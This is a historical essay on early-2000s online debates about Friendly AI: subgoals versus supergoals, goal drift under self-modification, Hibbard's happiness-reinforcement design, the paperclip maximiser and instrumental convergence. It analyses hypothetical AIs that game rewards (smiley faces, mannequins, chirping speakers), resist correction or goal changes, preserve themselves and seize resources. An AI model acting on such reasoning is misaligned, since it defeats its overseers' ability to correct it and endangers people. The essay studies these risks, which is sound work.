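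This fits as a description of what the agent is for, but the two systems differ in how a subgoal loses its value. When a cleanly causal AI learns that the room behind the door is empty, it recalculates and the door immediately becomes worthless. A reinforcement learner that has stored a high value for the door may go through it several more times before experience lowers that value. Without that experience, the value stays. Sandberg had noted a day earlier that in a complex world it is impossible to put limits on a learned policy's errors in situations the learner has never met.

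By 18 February 2002, Sandberg was less sure that the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal" applied to every AI. In some systems, such as reinforcement learners based on neural networks, he wrote, goals "emerge and compete dynamically", and it might not be meaningful or easy to use the terms at all. This was a serious limit on Yudkowsky's theory, because his arguments that a subgoal cannot take over concern only one architecture. An AI whose goals compete is more like Finney's society of agents than like the formula.

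### "Genes tried it"

Sandberg was writing in a new thread started by Zero Powers, "AI: This is how we do it". Zero Powers argued that an AI good at improving things would eventually consider its own place in the world and ask how to improve that. It could keep serving its "meat-puppet creators", divide its efforts, or abandon its creators and achieve its own purposes faster. He wanted to know how the AI would answer, or how anyone would stop it from asking. On 17 February, Yudkowsky referred him to *Creating Friendly AI* and complained that people were still asking the same questions as in 1999 without separating supergoals from subgoals.

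Zero Powers replied the next day that, as far as he understood it, the distinction "does not resolve the problem". He assumed the AI would be curious, generally intelligent and self-aware, and thought these properties inherently conflicted with Friendliness. He explained why in another message that night. Genes, he wrote, had tried to impose their goals on a superior, and this worked for a long time because human intelligence helped them spread. But people now pursue the subgoal of sex while avoiding the supergoal of having children. He had heard no sound argument that an AI would not do the same to its makers.

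This is the critics' best argument because it is based on something that has happened. A process shaped minds to serve an end, and once those minds became intelligent enough, they used their intelligence to pursue the means without serving the end.

Yudkowsky conceded on 19 February that the distinction was only "meant to clarify the question", and that the solution needed much more theory. He then explained why people had been able to escape evolution's control. They have evolved abilities for arguing about morality and choosing new moralities, which probably made little difference in the ancestral environment. Modern people also have far more recorded arguments, a better understanding of their own minds, and contraception, which separates what they want from the evolutionary reason they want it. He thought evolution lost control because it had "instructed" people to do things without telling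 them why.

Damien Sullivan put the point more simply the next day. He argued that nature had mostly made people want sex, and perhaps feel affection for a baby once they saw one, but had not made everyone want children. If it had, people would not have wanted to use birth control to avoid having them.

A couple who use contraception are consistently pursuing their own supergoals. Sex was a subgoal only in relation to evolution, so contraception is not a case of a subgoal overriding a supergoal within a mind. The example therefore gives no reason to think that greater intelligence makes a mind turn against what it values, and to that extent the theory met the objection.

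It does show that a maker can aim at one thing and produce a mind that values another. The difference may stay hidden as long as pursuing one also achieves the other, until intelligence and technology let the mind get what it values without achieving the maker's aim. Yudkowsky would have called this an error in specifying the supergoal, but it is just as dangerous to the maker under that name.

His remark about telling people why was the weakest part of the answer. Late on 19 February, Zero Powers imagined nature explaining to humans that food, sex and close relatives were merely subgoals for the survival of their genes. He asked whether being told this would have kept anyone loyal to that goal. Plainly it would not have, and people who learn about evolution today do not usually try to have as many children as possible. Explaining a goal's purpose cannot make a mind care about that purpose,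 though it can guide one that already does.

Sullivan replied that if nature had wired people explicitly to care about their genes, there would have been no conflict to resolve through honesty. He also rejected the assumption that self-awareness brings self-interest. Self-awareness doesn't make a mind care about itself, just as awareness of sparrows doesn't make it care about sparrows. This greatly weakens Zero Powers's three assumptions, none of which supplies a motive for revolt.

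Yudkowsky guessed that Zero Powers expected a self-aware AI to redesign its goals in its own interest. Yudkowsky said he feared the opposite, that without extra design work an AI's goals would be permanently stable even when they were stupid and wrong.

Leitl, who had called Friendliness "a mythical property", was not satisfied. On 19 February he asked whose interests the AI was supposed to serve, and how goals planted in a seed would last as it grew enormously in size and complexity. He also asked how the AI could judge a plan for improving itself if the effects would appear decades later and it could not yet compute them. In 2000 he had objected that "friendly" meant different things to different people, and suggested that Yudkowsky call his version "Eliezer-Friendly". The theory of subgoals does not settle whose interests count, since it works equally well for any supergoal. Yudkowsky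 had called that problem "content" and "acquisition", and hoped the AI would help solve it.

Sullivan's reply also left the programmers with a practical difficulty, because they would have to wire in the thing they wanted, whereas evolution had wired in something that merely accompanied it. In Emlyn's story, the designers repeated evolution's mistake because they got results by rewarding curiosity but not by rewarding friendliness.

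## Would an AI's original goal survive its rewriting of itself?

Even if programmers wired in the goal they wanted, a seed AI would then start rewriting the code that holds it, because self-improvement is one of the most obvious means to Friendliness. This gives a subgoal another way to displace its supergoal, since the AI could improve itself purely for the sake of Friendliness and still end up meaning something different by the word.

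In the spring of 2002, Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued on SL4 about how likely an AI's original goal was to survive its rewriting of itself. In his March post *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel summarised Yudkowsky as arguing that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will choose its modifications in order to be more Friendly, so the modified AI is very likely to be Friendly too. Goertzel thought this argument had a major weak point.

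### Friendliness as one node among many

Goertzel's design, Novamente, stored knowledge as a network of nodes joined by links, and some of the nodes were goals. To imitate Yudkowsky's hierarchy, the programmers would maintain the MaximizeFriendliness node's activation, a measure of how strongly it was engaged, and encourage the system to form "inheritance" links from other goals to that node.

An inheritance link classifies one goal under another, as "dog" is classified under "animal", while the links in Yudkowsky's design are predictions. A Novamente goal that stopped serving Friendliness would presumably keep some of its activation until the system adjusted its links.

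Goertzel had some practical evidence that deriving every value from a top-level goal might not work. In an essay that May, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, he reported that his team had found it necessary to give early prototypes a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. He thought a young AI has to know at once that using up all its memory is bad, without working this out from the long-run effects on other living beings and the universe. He thought programmers might be able to remove the built-in goal later.

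Yudkowsky saw no valid reason to turn a subgoal into a supergoal. He could have replied that the prototypes needed a stored belief rather than a separate value, since an AI can remember that running out of memory is harmful without deriving it each time. Removing the health goal later might also be harder than Goertzel hoped, because an AI that valued its own health would have a reason to resist.

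### Errors that build on one another

Goertzel's main argument applies to other designs as well as Novamente. He thought that an AI modifying itself, even while intending to stay Friendly, would almost inevitably at some point make a small error that left it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then use this poorer judgement to plan its next modification, and might approve a change that its earlier self would have rejected.

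The outcome depends on whether the AI repairs its errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that each rewrite makes the AI misjudge another 0.1 per cent of cases. After 500 rewrites, it misjudges about half of them. But if it also finds and repairs a tenth of its existing errors each time, its error rate levels off at about 1 per cent, where it repairs as many errors as it adds.

So Goertzel could be right that errors are inevitable but wrong that they accumulate. They will accumulate if the AI can't recognise its old errors, and to recognise them it needs a standard that the errors have not damaged.

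He added that the AI's concept of Friendliness might drift slowly through successful modifications, without any error. To prevent this, the AI could be given a second goal of never letting that concept change substantially, but Goertzel thought this goal would be very hard to achieve because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others.

Suppose an AI understands Friendliness partly as not harming people. It studies biology and psychology, and revises its concept of a person so that someone in a deep coma no longer counts as one. The node for Friendliness is unchanged, but it no longer protects coma patients. A rule against editing the node would not have prevented this, and a rule against editing anything connected to it would stop the AI from learning.

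An AI that wants to preserve its supergoal may be unable to do so. Goertzel thought that even a superhuman Novamente probably could not keep the full meaning of Friendliness constant through large changes to itself. He allowed that an advanced AI might discover a technique for doing so that people could not imagine, but by then its idea of Friendliness might already have drifted from the programmers'.

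His tentative remedy was to have the AI live in a community of Friendly humans, which would make it more likely to keep a human notion of Friendliness. People who often interact tend to keep the same definitions of concepts, and he saw this as a key part of culture. He did not think the remedy was guaranteed to work, and it would work less well as the AI grew, since a mind that thinks much faster than people would spend very little of its time talking with them.

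### The weather comparison

The subject came up again on 3 May, when Wei Dai started the SL4 thread "supergoal stability" (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*).

Dai had earlier expected superintelligences to have stable goals. Clements (2002), in *Stablity of SIs*, quotes Dai's explanation that people and societies change because individuals die and others replace them, attractive ideas turn out not to work, and people learn surprising things about reality. Dai presumed that superintelligences would not have these problems and thought they might quickly settle on permanent long-term goals. Even if this is right, those goals need not be the ones their programmers chose. Goertzel worried about what would happen while the AI was still becoming superintelligent.

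In the new thread, Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He wrote that nobody who has worked with complex nonlinear systems expects to predict their stability easily from first principles. Informal arguments about the stability of weather systems had been popular until the 1970s, when the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's older work became well known. Lorenz had found that weather is chaotic, meaning a tiny difference in starting conditions can grow until it changes the whole forecast. Goertzel suspected that the real study of goal systems would begin only once researchers could experiment on AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees.

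The comparison is a good reason to distrust intuition, but it doesn't show that goals will drift. A chaotic system can be unpredictable in its details and still stay within limits. Nobody can forecast the exact temperature in London a year from now, but it will not be 80 degrees Celsius. Similarly, an AI's individual decisions might be unpredictable even if its goal never changed.

The comparison also applies to Goertzel's own intuitions. In his May essay he rated the chance that Yudkowsky's approach would go wrong as "extremely high", and guessed that Yudkowsky rated it fairly low. He admitted that no adequate scientific or mathematical framework existed for estimating it.

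Experiments with chimpanzee-level AIs could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could check whether goals in a network like Novamente shifted as it learned, and whether heavily used subgoals gained influence. But Yudkowsky was relying on an AI that could understand its own goal system and choose its modifications with its goal in mind, which a chimpanzee-level AI probably could not do. He could therefore blame any drift on the AI being too simple to protect its goals. Goertzel could also discount a stable result because the AI had not yet rewritten itself drastically.

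### "More than random drift"

Yudkowsky replied the same day that it might be wrong to think of a Friendly AI as a complex nonlinear system. He described it as an intelligent being, capable of making choices. If someone looked at the finished AI and saw a self-modifying goal system with nonlinear dynamics, rather than "a mind that understands philosophy and is trying to improve itself", he thought its designers would have failed completely. In his view, anyone who saw its development as random drift would be overlooking the forces that made it more than that.

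A mind can be a complex nonlinear system and still make choices, as human minds do. Goertzel's argument about errors also applies when an AI chooses its changes deliberately. If it judges every modification by a slightly mistaken standard, it may move steadily in the wrong direction.

Yudkowsky did not expect intelligence and choice to protect Friendliness automatically. He replied that designers would have to understand what produces these qualities, because they were part of what the designers were creating. Moral arguments would not help them create an AI that listens to moral arguments, since such arguments work only on a mind that already listens.

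He was wary of analogies for the same reason. He thought creating a Friendly AI was more like developing a personal philosophy than commanding a human or building a tool. But even this better analogy leads people to expect human behaviour that an AI will not show unless somebody designs it in. His reply therefore describes what a successful Friendly AI would be like, but does not establish that anyone could build one.

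### Are subgoals beliefs or forces?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also had different ideas of what a subgoal is. In the cleanly causal goal system of *Creating Friendly AI*, subgoals are only beliefs. Yudkowsky had written in the September 2000 message in which he raised the brittle-supergoal problem that subgoals of this kind have "no programmatic status" and are only common intermediate steps toward the supergoal.

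An AI of this kind could lose all its subgoals in a rewrite and work them out again from its supergoal and its knowledge of the world. It would not become attached to self-improvement, however often it improved itself, because the design has nowhere to store such an attachment.

Goertzel distinguished basic values from derived ones, roughly as Yudkowsky distinguished supergoals from subgoals, but said that in any real mind the basic values also get some of their strength from the derived ones. For example, if someone becomes a nurse to help people, years of nursing may make them care more about helping people. If an AI worked this way, a subgoal it pursued constantly, such as self-improvement, could change the goals it served.

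Suppose an AI has been improving itself for years and then learns that further improvement would help nobody. In Yudkowsky's design, it would have no reason to continue. In Goertzel's, the goal of self-improvement might still have its activation and its links to other goals, and the AI might go on pursuing it until these weakened.

This difference matters because the mailing-list critics feared a takeover in which a subgoal becomes strong enough to compete with the supergoal. A cleanly causal design would prevent this if programmers could build one and it stayed cleanly causal through many rewrites. Goertzel doubted that either condition would hold. He believed that intelligence depends on fluidity and self-organisation, and that an AI might delete fixed moral rules or reinterpret their words.

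The design does not protect against errors in the supergoal itself. If an AI's idea of Friendliness has changed, the AI will derive all its subgoals from the changed version, and it can be dangerous even if it derives them flawlessly. To protect the supergoal, Yudkowsky relied on the AI treating its idea of Friendliness as an approximation that people could help it correct.

The argument about goals was part of a much broader disagreement about minds. On 4 May, in another SL4 thread, Yudkowsky told Goertzel that Novamente felt alien to him because, in his opinion, Goertzel was "doing everything wrong". Goertzel had said that he and a colleague, Pei Wang, could remove about three-quarters of their differences by finding a shared language. Yudkowsky thought a shared language might remove only a quarter of his differences with Goertzel, or less.

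### Which values would last?

Goertzel's essay also proposed a different set of values for the top of the hierarchy. In his "dual network", the higher levels are more abstract, so he considered Friendliness to humans too concrete for the top. He also thought Friendliness unnatural for a mind very unlike a human one. He expected self-modification to soon rearrange an AI's values into the dual-network form, whatever their original order.

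He preferred to start with values that programmers could define mathematically, such as creating new patterns, knowing diverse patterns and preserving old ones that had been useful. Novamente had a "PleasureNode", which he compared to the signals that carry pleasure into the human brain, and he could wire it to respond to these values directly. He could not do the same for life or happiness, because a young AI would not know how to recognise either. Its teachers would have to give it pleasure when it was near living things or happy people, until it learned to value them.

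Goertzel guessed that abstract values were the most likely to survive, that values such as life and happiness had "at least a prayer", and that narrower rules such as "be good to humans" were the most likely to drift.

Yudkowsky (2002), in *Ben's _Thoughts on AI Morality_*, answered that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of plans. Categories run from the abstract to the concrete, while plans run from causes to effects. For example, "furniture" includes "chair", which includes "rocking chair". A goal can be at the end of a plan without being an especially abstract category.

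He argued that goals usually involve categories of medium abstraction, which psychologists call basic-level categories. "Chair" is one, because people can picture a generic chair but not generic furniture. He thought people could already think easily about much of Friendliness at this level, and that an AI might come to think about it the same way.

To him, even a highly abstract version of Friendliness did not seem very difficult to stabilise, as long as the AI kept getting feedback and knew how its abstract ideas were related to concrete ones. The feedback could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes or no button.

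Yudkowsky was right that a goal can be abstract without being a supergoal. In the commuter's chain of errands, money is more abstract than a car door, but it may still be only a means of buying food. This weakens Goertzel's argument against putting Friendliness at the top, though abstract values might still survive rewriting better for some other reason.

If Goertzel's guess about survival was right, his proposal had a serious drawback, because the values most likely to last would be the ones that don't concern people. An AI that kept its love of new patterns but lost its concern for life would have all the usual reasons to gather matter and computing power, and no reason to leave people alone. Being good to humans would also be a derived value in such an AI, so the AI would hold to it only as long as it served more basic values.

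The button that Yudkowsky suggested and the community that Goertzel hoped for would both let people correct an AI's idea of Friendliness, but both depend on the AI continuing to value the correction. The AI might gradually come to misunderstand what the button meant, or conclude that its human friends were the ones who had drifted.

### Drift or freezing

Yudkowsky was at least as worried that an AI's goals would stop changing too soon. In December 2002 he discussed this on SL4 with Bill Hibbard, who wanted human happiness to reinforce the behaviour of superintelligent machines and human unhappiness to discourage it. Yudkowsky objected that a simple system of this kind "flash-freezes itself" as soon as it can modify itself. It would remove the parts that carry out reinforcement because they might change its current goals, and any mistake still in those goals would then be permanent.

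An AI's values could drift at first and then freeze. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, written some years later, Yudkowsky described an AI built by researchers with only shallow insight. It improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does. Once it is intelligent enough to guarantee that each improvement preserves its values, they freeze permanently. Yudkowsky thus conceded part of Goertzel's argument. His account also fits Dai's expectation that a superintelligence's goals would be stable, but the stable goals might be the wrong ones. Yudkowsky still thought that researchers with deep enough insight could build a Friendly AI that avoided this path.

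Goertzel became somewhat more hopeful. In *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems* (2008), he defined "goal drift" as a gradual change in an AI's top-level goal through the unintended effects of revising its own code. He modelled repeated self-modification as a function applied repeatedly to its own output, and suggested using results from the theory of iterated random functions. His analysis suggested that goals people would want might plausibly survive. He stressed that he had proved nothing and that it was still unclear how serious the problem would be in practice.

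He also considered making goal preservation a goal in its own right for an AI, much as he had in 2002. An anonymous commenter objected that any goal an AI must trade off against helpfulness will reduce how much help it can expect to give. An AI that cares only about helping already has a reason to protect that goal in almost every case. The commenter asked why the AI should keep the goal in the rare cases where abandoning it would produce more help.

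The objection works for an AI that can reliably tell which cases are which. Goertzel originally worried that an AI might lose that ability without noticing. He was still working on the problem more than twenty years later. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel 2024) explores ways to keep an AI's goals stable or, failing that, to moderate how they change.

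## How did the argument change between 2003 and 2005?

Goertzel had asked whether an AI would keep a good goal. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, asked whether the Singularity Institute had a definite goal to preserve. Over the next year, the argument moved away from subgoals that might corrupt a good supergoal, and Yudkowsky worried more about an AI that faithfully served a wrong one.

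### An undefined supergoal

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, complained that the Institute's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so whoever built an AI could interpret them to suit themselves. He expected corporations to build AIs for profit and governments to build them for political and military power, and he wanted a public movement to force regulation on both.

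Hibbard also objected to the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI*. To apply it, an AI would have to know most people well enough to separate what all human minds share from what varies between individuals. He thought only a superintelligence could do this, and Yudkowsky had left the values that would guide the AI until then to its programmers.

Yudkowsky conceded much of this in his reply the next day. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and found it alarming that he could not yet specify the whole path. A finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information the AI could sense, and computations it knew how to perform.

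Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about the danger. Hibbard feared that selfish people would give an AI selfish goals and get what they asked for. Yudkowsky thought they would get something else, because "the AI would not hear what they thought they had said". He expected anyone without a deep understanding of the problem to make a fatal mistake in the goal.

### Quintillions of mannequins

Hibbard had proposed a definite goal in a 2001 journal article, in a paragraph that Yudkowsky later quoted in full. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then hard-wire the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as the basic values that reinforced their behaviour.

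On 11 May 2003, Hibbard argued that a simple measure of happiness would be enough to start with. A baby loves its mother because of touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds, and as its mind develops it connects these with a much richer set of values about her. He expected any truly intelligent AI to develop a model of what makes people happy in the long term in the same way.

Yudkowsky answered on 29 May. An AI could satisfy this standard by drugging people, he wrote, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins".

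One quintillion mannequins would be about 170 million for every person then alive. If the AI added up the happiness it detected, living people would contribute almost nothing to the total. To build the mannequins, it would need raw materials, energy and factories, and it would have to prevent anyone from stopping it. *Creating Friendly AI* had led readers to expect these means, but Yudkowsky did not list them or call them convergent.

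He added that the design would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace people, or calculated that it would lose a fight with them. In 2001 he had argued that any weak AI has a reason to get along with people. For this design, that meant the programmers would see good results as long as they could still correct the AI.

Hibbard replied on 30 May that a machine which reacted so directly to a stimulus would not be intelligent. An intelligent mind, he argued, would predict the long-term effects of its behaviour and would associate happiness with a loving family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. As an example, he said he was moved by the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, which he called a "simple, grounded value", but had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

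The example counts against his argument. A tape recording would supply the sound, so if he doesn't want one, he must value his wife's happiness and treat the sound as a sign of it. An AI that valued the sound for itself would accept the recording.

Hibbard's AI would learn concern for families and friendship, but in Yudkowsky's terminology this would be only a subgoal of producing smiles. In a cleanly causal goal system, the AI would lose that concern once it could produce smiles more efficiently without living people. Yudkowsky had made subgoals strictly subordinate in order to keep a Friendly AI Friendly. But an AI with the wrong supergoal might be safer for people if, as the mailing-list critics argued, a long-pursued subgoal acquired some value of its own.

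Hibbard also made a better point, that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any grounded definition of values, meaning one tied to something the AI can observe, and that the Institute avoided it only by leaving its own supergoal ungrounded. Yudkowsky had said three weeks earlier that a finished theory would have to be grounded in much this way, so he still had to explain how his supergoal would avoid the mannequin problem.

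### Telling things apart and classifying them

Hibbard and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2006, when Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 article in a draft book chapter. Their messages make the earlier disagreement clearer. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would not be fooled by a picture of a smiley face. Yudkowsky agreed that it could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but said the issue was whether it would put them in different categories.

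He imagined training an AI on images of three human smiles, marked as good, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. Both "a person smiling" and "anything shaped like a smile" fit these examples. When the AI later encounters tiny smiley faces, it can't determine from the training images which rule its makers intended, however intelligent it is.

The programmers could add smiley faces to the bad examples, but they would have to think of every other substitute. A young AI would lack the technology to make the substitutes itself, so its behavior would not reveal the problem.

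Hibbard called the scenario inconsistent because it assumed an AI intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to learn what everyone means by "human". People agree on most classifications, and he thought an AI would learn to share them if agreement with people reinforced its learning. He had already revised his design along these lines. In a 2004 paper, he replaced hard-wired recognition with a version that the AI would keep relearning from people. In a 2005 paper, he told designers to use signs of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure.

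The revisions would help with honest errors, because people could correct the AI as new cases came up. But Yudkowsky thought the problem would reappear in another form. An AI rewarded for agreement could build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" It might know that nobody had meant this, but it would act on that knowledge only if its supergoal gave it a reason to.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, pointed out that reinforcement learning separates an AI's motives from its means, and that Yudkowsky made the same separation. Their agreement on this shows how far the dispute had moved from earlier ones. In 2000, critics had expected the means to take over from the motives, whereas Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether the motives would be the ones the AI's designers intended.

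### Paperclips

On 11 March 2003, two months before Hibbard's critique, Yudkowsky mentioned on the Extropians list an intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Paperclips, unlike smiles, have no connection with what people want. He did not explain the example or present it as new.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a conference in Germany in the summer of 2003, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that an artificial mind need not have human motives. Later in the paper, he described how a well-meaning team of programmers might create such an AI by making a serious mistake in designing its goal system. The AI would turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

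The paperclip example shows less about resources than the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe does. Paperclips are made of matter, so an AI that wants as many as possible obviously wants matter. It is much less obvious that an AI that wants a proof would too. Bostrom's factories are a means of making paperclips, but he did not argue that AIs with other goals would also want to convert the Earth. He listed powerful computers, advanced weapons and self-reproducing space probes among the things a superintelligence could probably develop, but did not claim that most superintelligences would have a reason to want them.

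Bostrom came closer to a general claim when he discussed changes of goal. He argued that an AI whose top goal is X will not rationally turn itself into something that wants Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. The argument works for any X, and he said the paperclip AI would resist "with all its might" any attempt to alter its goal.

Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001, but as a warning, because an AI that protects its goals also protects any mistakes in them. Bostrom found the argument reassuring. He wrote that a true friend wants to go on caring about you, and that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will at least not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. This does not rule out the accidental drift that worried Goertzel.

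Bostrom limited the argument to AIs with a clearly identified top goal, which he thought people might not have. He recommended building a superintelligence with such a goal because the goal would then be stable. This advice is good only if the programmers choose the right goal. If they choose making paperclips, the same stability prevents them from correcting it.

Bostrom cited *Creating Friendly AI* when he wrote that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, and he used the word "supergoal", but he did not credit anyone with the paperclip example. He may have written the paper before Yudkowsky's message appeared, since authors usually submit conference papers months in advance. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, now credits Yudkowsky with the idea. An earlier version of the entry traced it to conversations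 between the two men around 2003.

Someone later searched the Extropians archive and SL4's 21,302 messages for an earlier mention of paperclips and found none. Yudkowsky believes he wrote one, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it.

He has also said that people misunderstood the example. He meant an AI whose makers gave it one goal but whose internal processes settled on another that looks arbitrary to people. In Bostrom's version, the programmers make their mistake in the design itself. The difference matters for preventing the failure, although the finished AI would do the same things with the Earth in either case.

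### What did the 2004 text keep?

In May 2004, Yudkowsky replaced his old definition of Friendliness. He proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would then act on the wishes that most of them strongly shared. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would not give him what he wants.

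Yudkowsky divided the problem of Friendly AI into three parts. Keeping a goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself was "relatively straightforward" in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder, and designing a framework for a goal that did not automatically wipe out humanity was the hardest.

The easiest part in this ranking was the one he had disputed with Goertzel two years earlier. He left the technical side out of the essay, so it gave Goertzel no new reason to agree.

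He illustrated the hardest part with two AIs. Users press a button to reward the first AI when it pleases them, and it fills the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing its total reward. The second learns to make people smile, and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

The first AI in the 2004 example resembles the one with a counter of goals achieved, which Yudkowsky had dismissed in 2001. But in the 2004 example the programmers made the reward the AI's real goal, so the reward does not have to displace another goal, and the AI has not malfunctioned by its own standards.

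He did not use the words "supergoal" or "subgoal" in the essay, or mention convergent subgoals. When he wrote about convergence, he meant people's wishes coming together as they learned more. He also did not argue that most AIs would want a solar system's worth of matter. He hardly needed that argument for his examples, because the AI in them turns the matter directly into the thing it values.

He did keep one premise of the computronium argument, that an AI will sacrifice whatever its goals fail to notice. He now applied it to human values in general, which he pictured as a sum of hundreds of separate drives:

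U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

If programmers write ten commandments for an AI and manage to give it rough copies of the first ten terms, it will completely disregard the other 235. It might, for example, keep everyone from harm but deprive them of liberty. Yudkowsky considered even this outcome optimistic, because he expected people who proposed such lists to get the technical work wrong and kill everyone.

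He also kept his assumption that programmers would make mistakes. He recalled realising early on that an AI with a constant utility function, or fixed measure of what it values, would not let anyone tamper with it. He had therefore looked for a goal that people could still correct as the AI rewrote itself. He judged that his younger self had come "not even close" to the right theory, but he could see the beginnings of the new theory in his earlier thinking.

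Under the new proposal, an AI that found people's wishes too chaotic to predict would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down. If humanity's extrapolated wish was for the system not to exist, it would replace itself or shut down. This fits Yudkowsky's view in 2001 that survival is only a means. But an AI that had learned a slightly wrong version of "what humanity would want" would shut down only if that version required it, and might resist people who tried to correct it.

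Yudkowsky advised against building his own ideas for a pleasant future into the AI, partly because they were "means to an end". This was close to his earlier rule against turning the programmers' subgoals into supergoals, but he had dropped much of the rest of his earlier argument. In 2006 he told Hibbard that he could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would call correct, though some of its criticisms of other methods still held.

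### Little discussion of convergence

Explicit discussion of convergent subgoals is hard to find in the list posts of these years. The search of both archives was for paperclips, which are only one example of the general idea. The earliest discussion of a paperclip maximiser it found on SL4 was in June 2004, when members already treated the maximiser as a familiar idea. Neither Hibbard nor Yudkowsky used the phrase "convergent subgoal" in their May 2003 exchange.

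The 2004 essay also came with a new rule for SL4. Anyone who wanted to argue about what kind of world extrapolated volition would produce first had to donate to the Singularity Institute. Rates ranged from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Yudkowsky exempted technical discussion and anyone pointing out a problem, so a member could have raised convergent subgoals without donating.

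The Hibbard dispute suggests one reason people seldom did. Hibbard denied that an intelligent machine trained to value human happiness would want quintillions of mannequins. He did not dispute that a superintelligence could gather enough matter to build them, or that it would do so if it wanted them.

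## How close did this come to the later thesis of instrumental convergence?

Convergent subgoals became the subject of a whole paper in November 2007, when Steve Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) on his website. He called them "drives", meaning tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) is the transcript of a ten-minute version he gave in Memphis in March 2008. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis.

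The table compares their arguments with those in *Creating Friendly AI*.

| | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007–08 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General claim | Some subgoals arise under many supergoals even if nobody designs them in | Almost every sufficiently powerful AI will have certain drives unless designers counteract them | Agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to pursue some of the same means |
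| Survival | A simple way to keep a mind with the right goals in existence | A chess robot that is switched off plays no more chess | An agent that is still around later can help to achieve its goals |
| Goal preservation | A future self without one of the present goals will not pursue it | Maximising some other utility is a poor way to maximise the present one | A future self is likelier to achieve the present goals if it still has them |
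| Self-improvement | A more effective mind with the right goals achieves more | One improvement brings better performance for ever after | Better reasoning leads to better decisions |
| Resources | Even a tiny gain justifies converting the solar system if no goal notices what is there | Almost any goal goes better with more space, time, energy and matter | Advanced technology makes resources useful for almost anything and cheap to gather |
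| Exceptions | Once-off goals; goals that contradict the usual means; goals the AI treats as approximations | Three unusual cases in which an AI would change its own goals | Four reasons to change goals; any means that costs more than it is worth |
| Danger | "Not a killer problem" for a Friendly AI, but catastrophic if Friendliness fails | Harm by default, even from harmless-sounding goals | Nobody can assume that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal will leave people alone |

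Yudkowsky had the general claim in 2001, and all four means in the table, but he placed them in a short section four levels down in the document's numbering. He derived both survival and self-improvement from one argument, that an AI wants the future to contain a capable mind that shares its goals. The later authors argued for each separately.

On survival, the 2001 argument is closer to Bostrom's than to Omohundro's. Omohundro reasoned that a chess robot will resist being turned off because it could then play no more games. This doesn't explain why the robot should object to being replaced by a better player with the same goal, and the argument about the stranger from Aldebaran implies that it shouldn't. Bostrom similarly thought that, for software that can copy itself or move between bodies, keeping its goals was in a sense more fundamental than keeping any particular body or memory.

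Omohundro expected an AI to treat any barrier to self-improvement as a problem to solve. If programmers gave the AI a revulsion to changing its own code, it might build other agents to run the changed code, or add a new layer of software and change that instead. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that nobody can coerce a self-modifying AI, because it can directly change how desirable anything is.

Bostrom was more cautious, pointing out that an AI with reliable expert advisers might have little need for more intelligence of its own. Similarly, a sea squirt larva has less need for its brain once it has swum to a suitable rock and attached itself permanently, and it then digests part of that brain.

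He went further than Yudkowsky on resources, however. He argued that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have a reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, because it could use them to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. A single successful probe that copied itself could begin the expansion, so even a small benefit might justify launching one. He made an exception for an AI whose rivals had already taken everything within reach.

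Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", because it suggests a psychological pull that willpower might resist. He noted that most people have a reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Yudkowsky had made much the same point when he denied that convergent subgoals have "magical powers".

### Why would an AI reason this way at all?

Yudkowsky described an AI that chooses actions by their expected desirability because he wanted programmers to build one that way. Omohundro argued that a powerful AI would come to behave this way however its programmers designed it. He said his argument applied to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, and to every system discussed at the conference. If he was right, even an AI that began as a network of competing goals, like Goertzel's Novamente, would end up with something like a supergoal.

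He relied on the expected utility theorem from economics. As he stated it, an agent must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, or others can exploit it.

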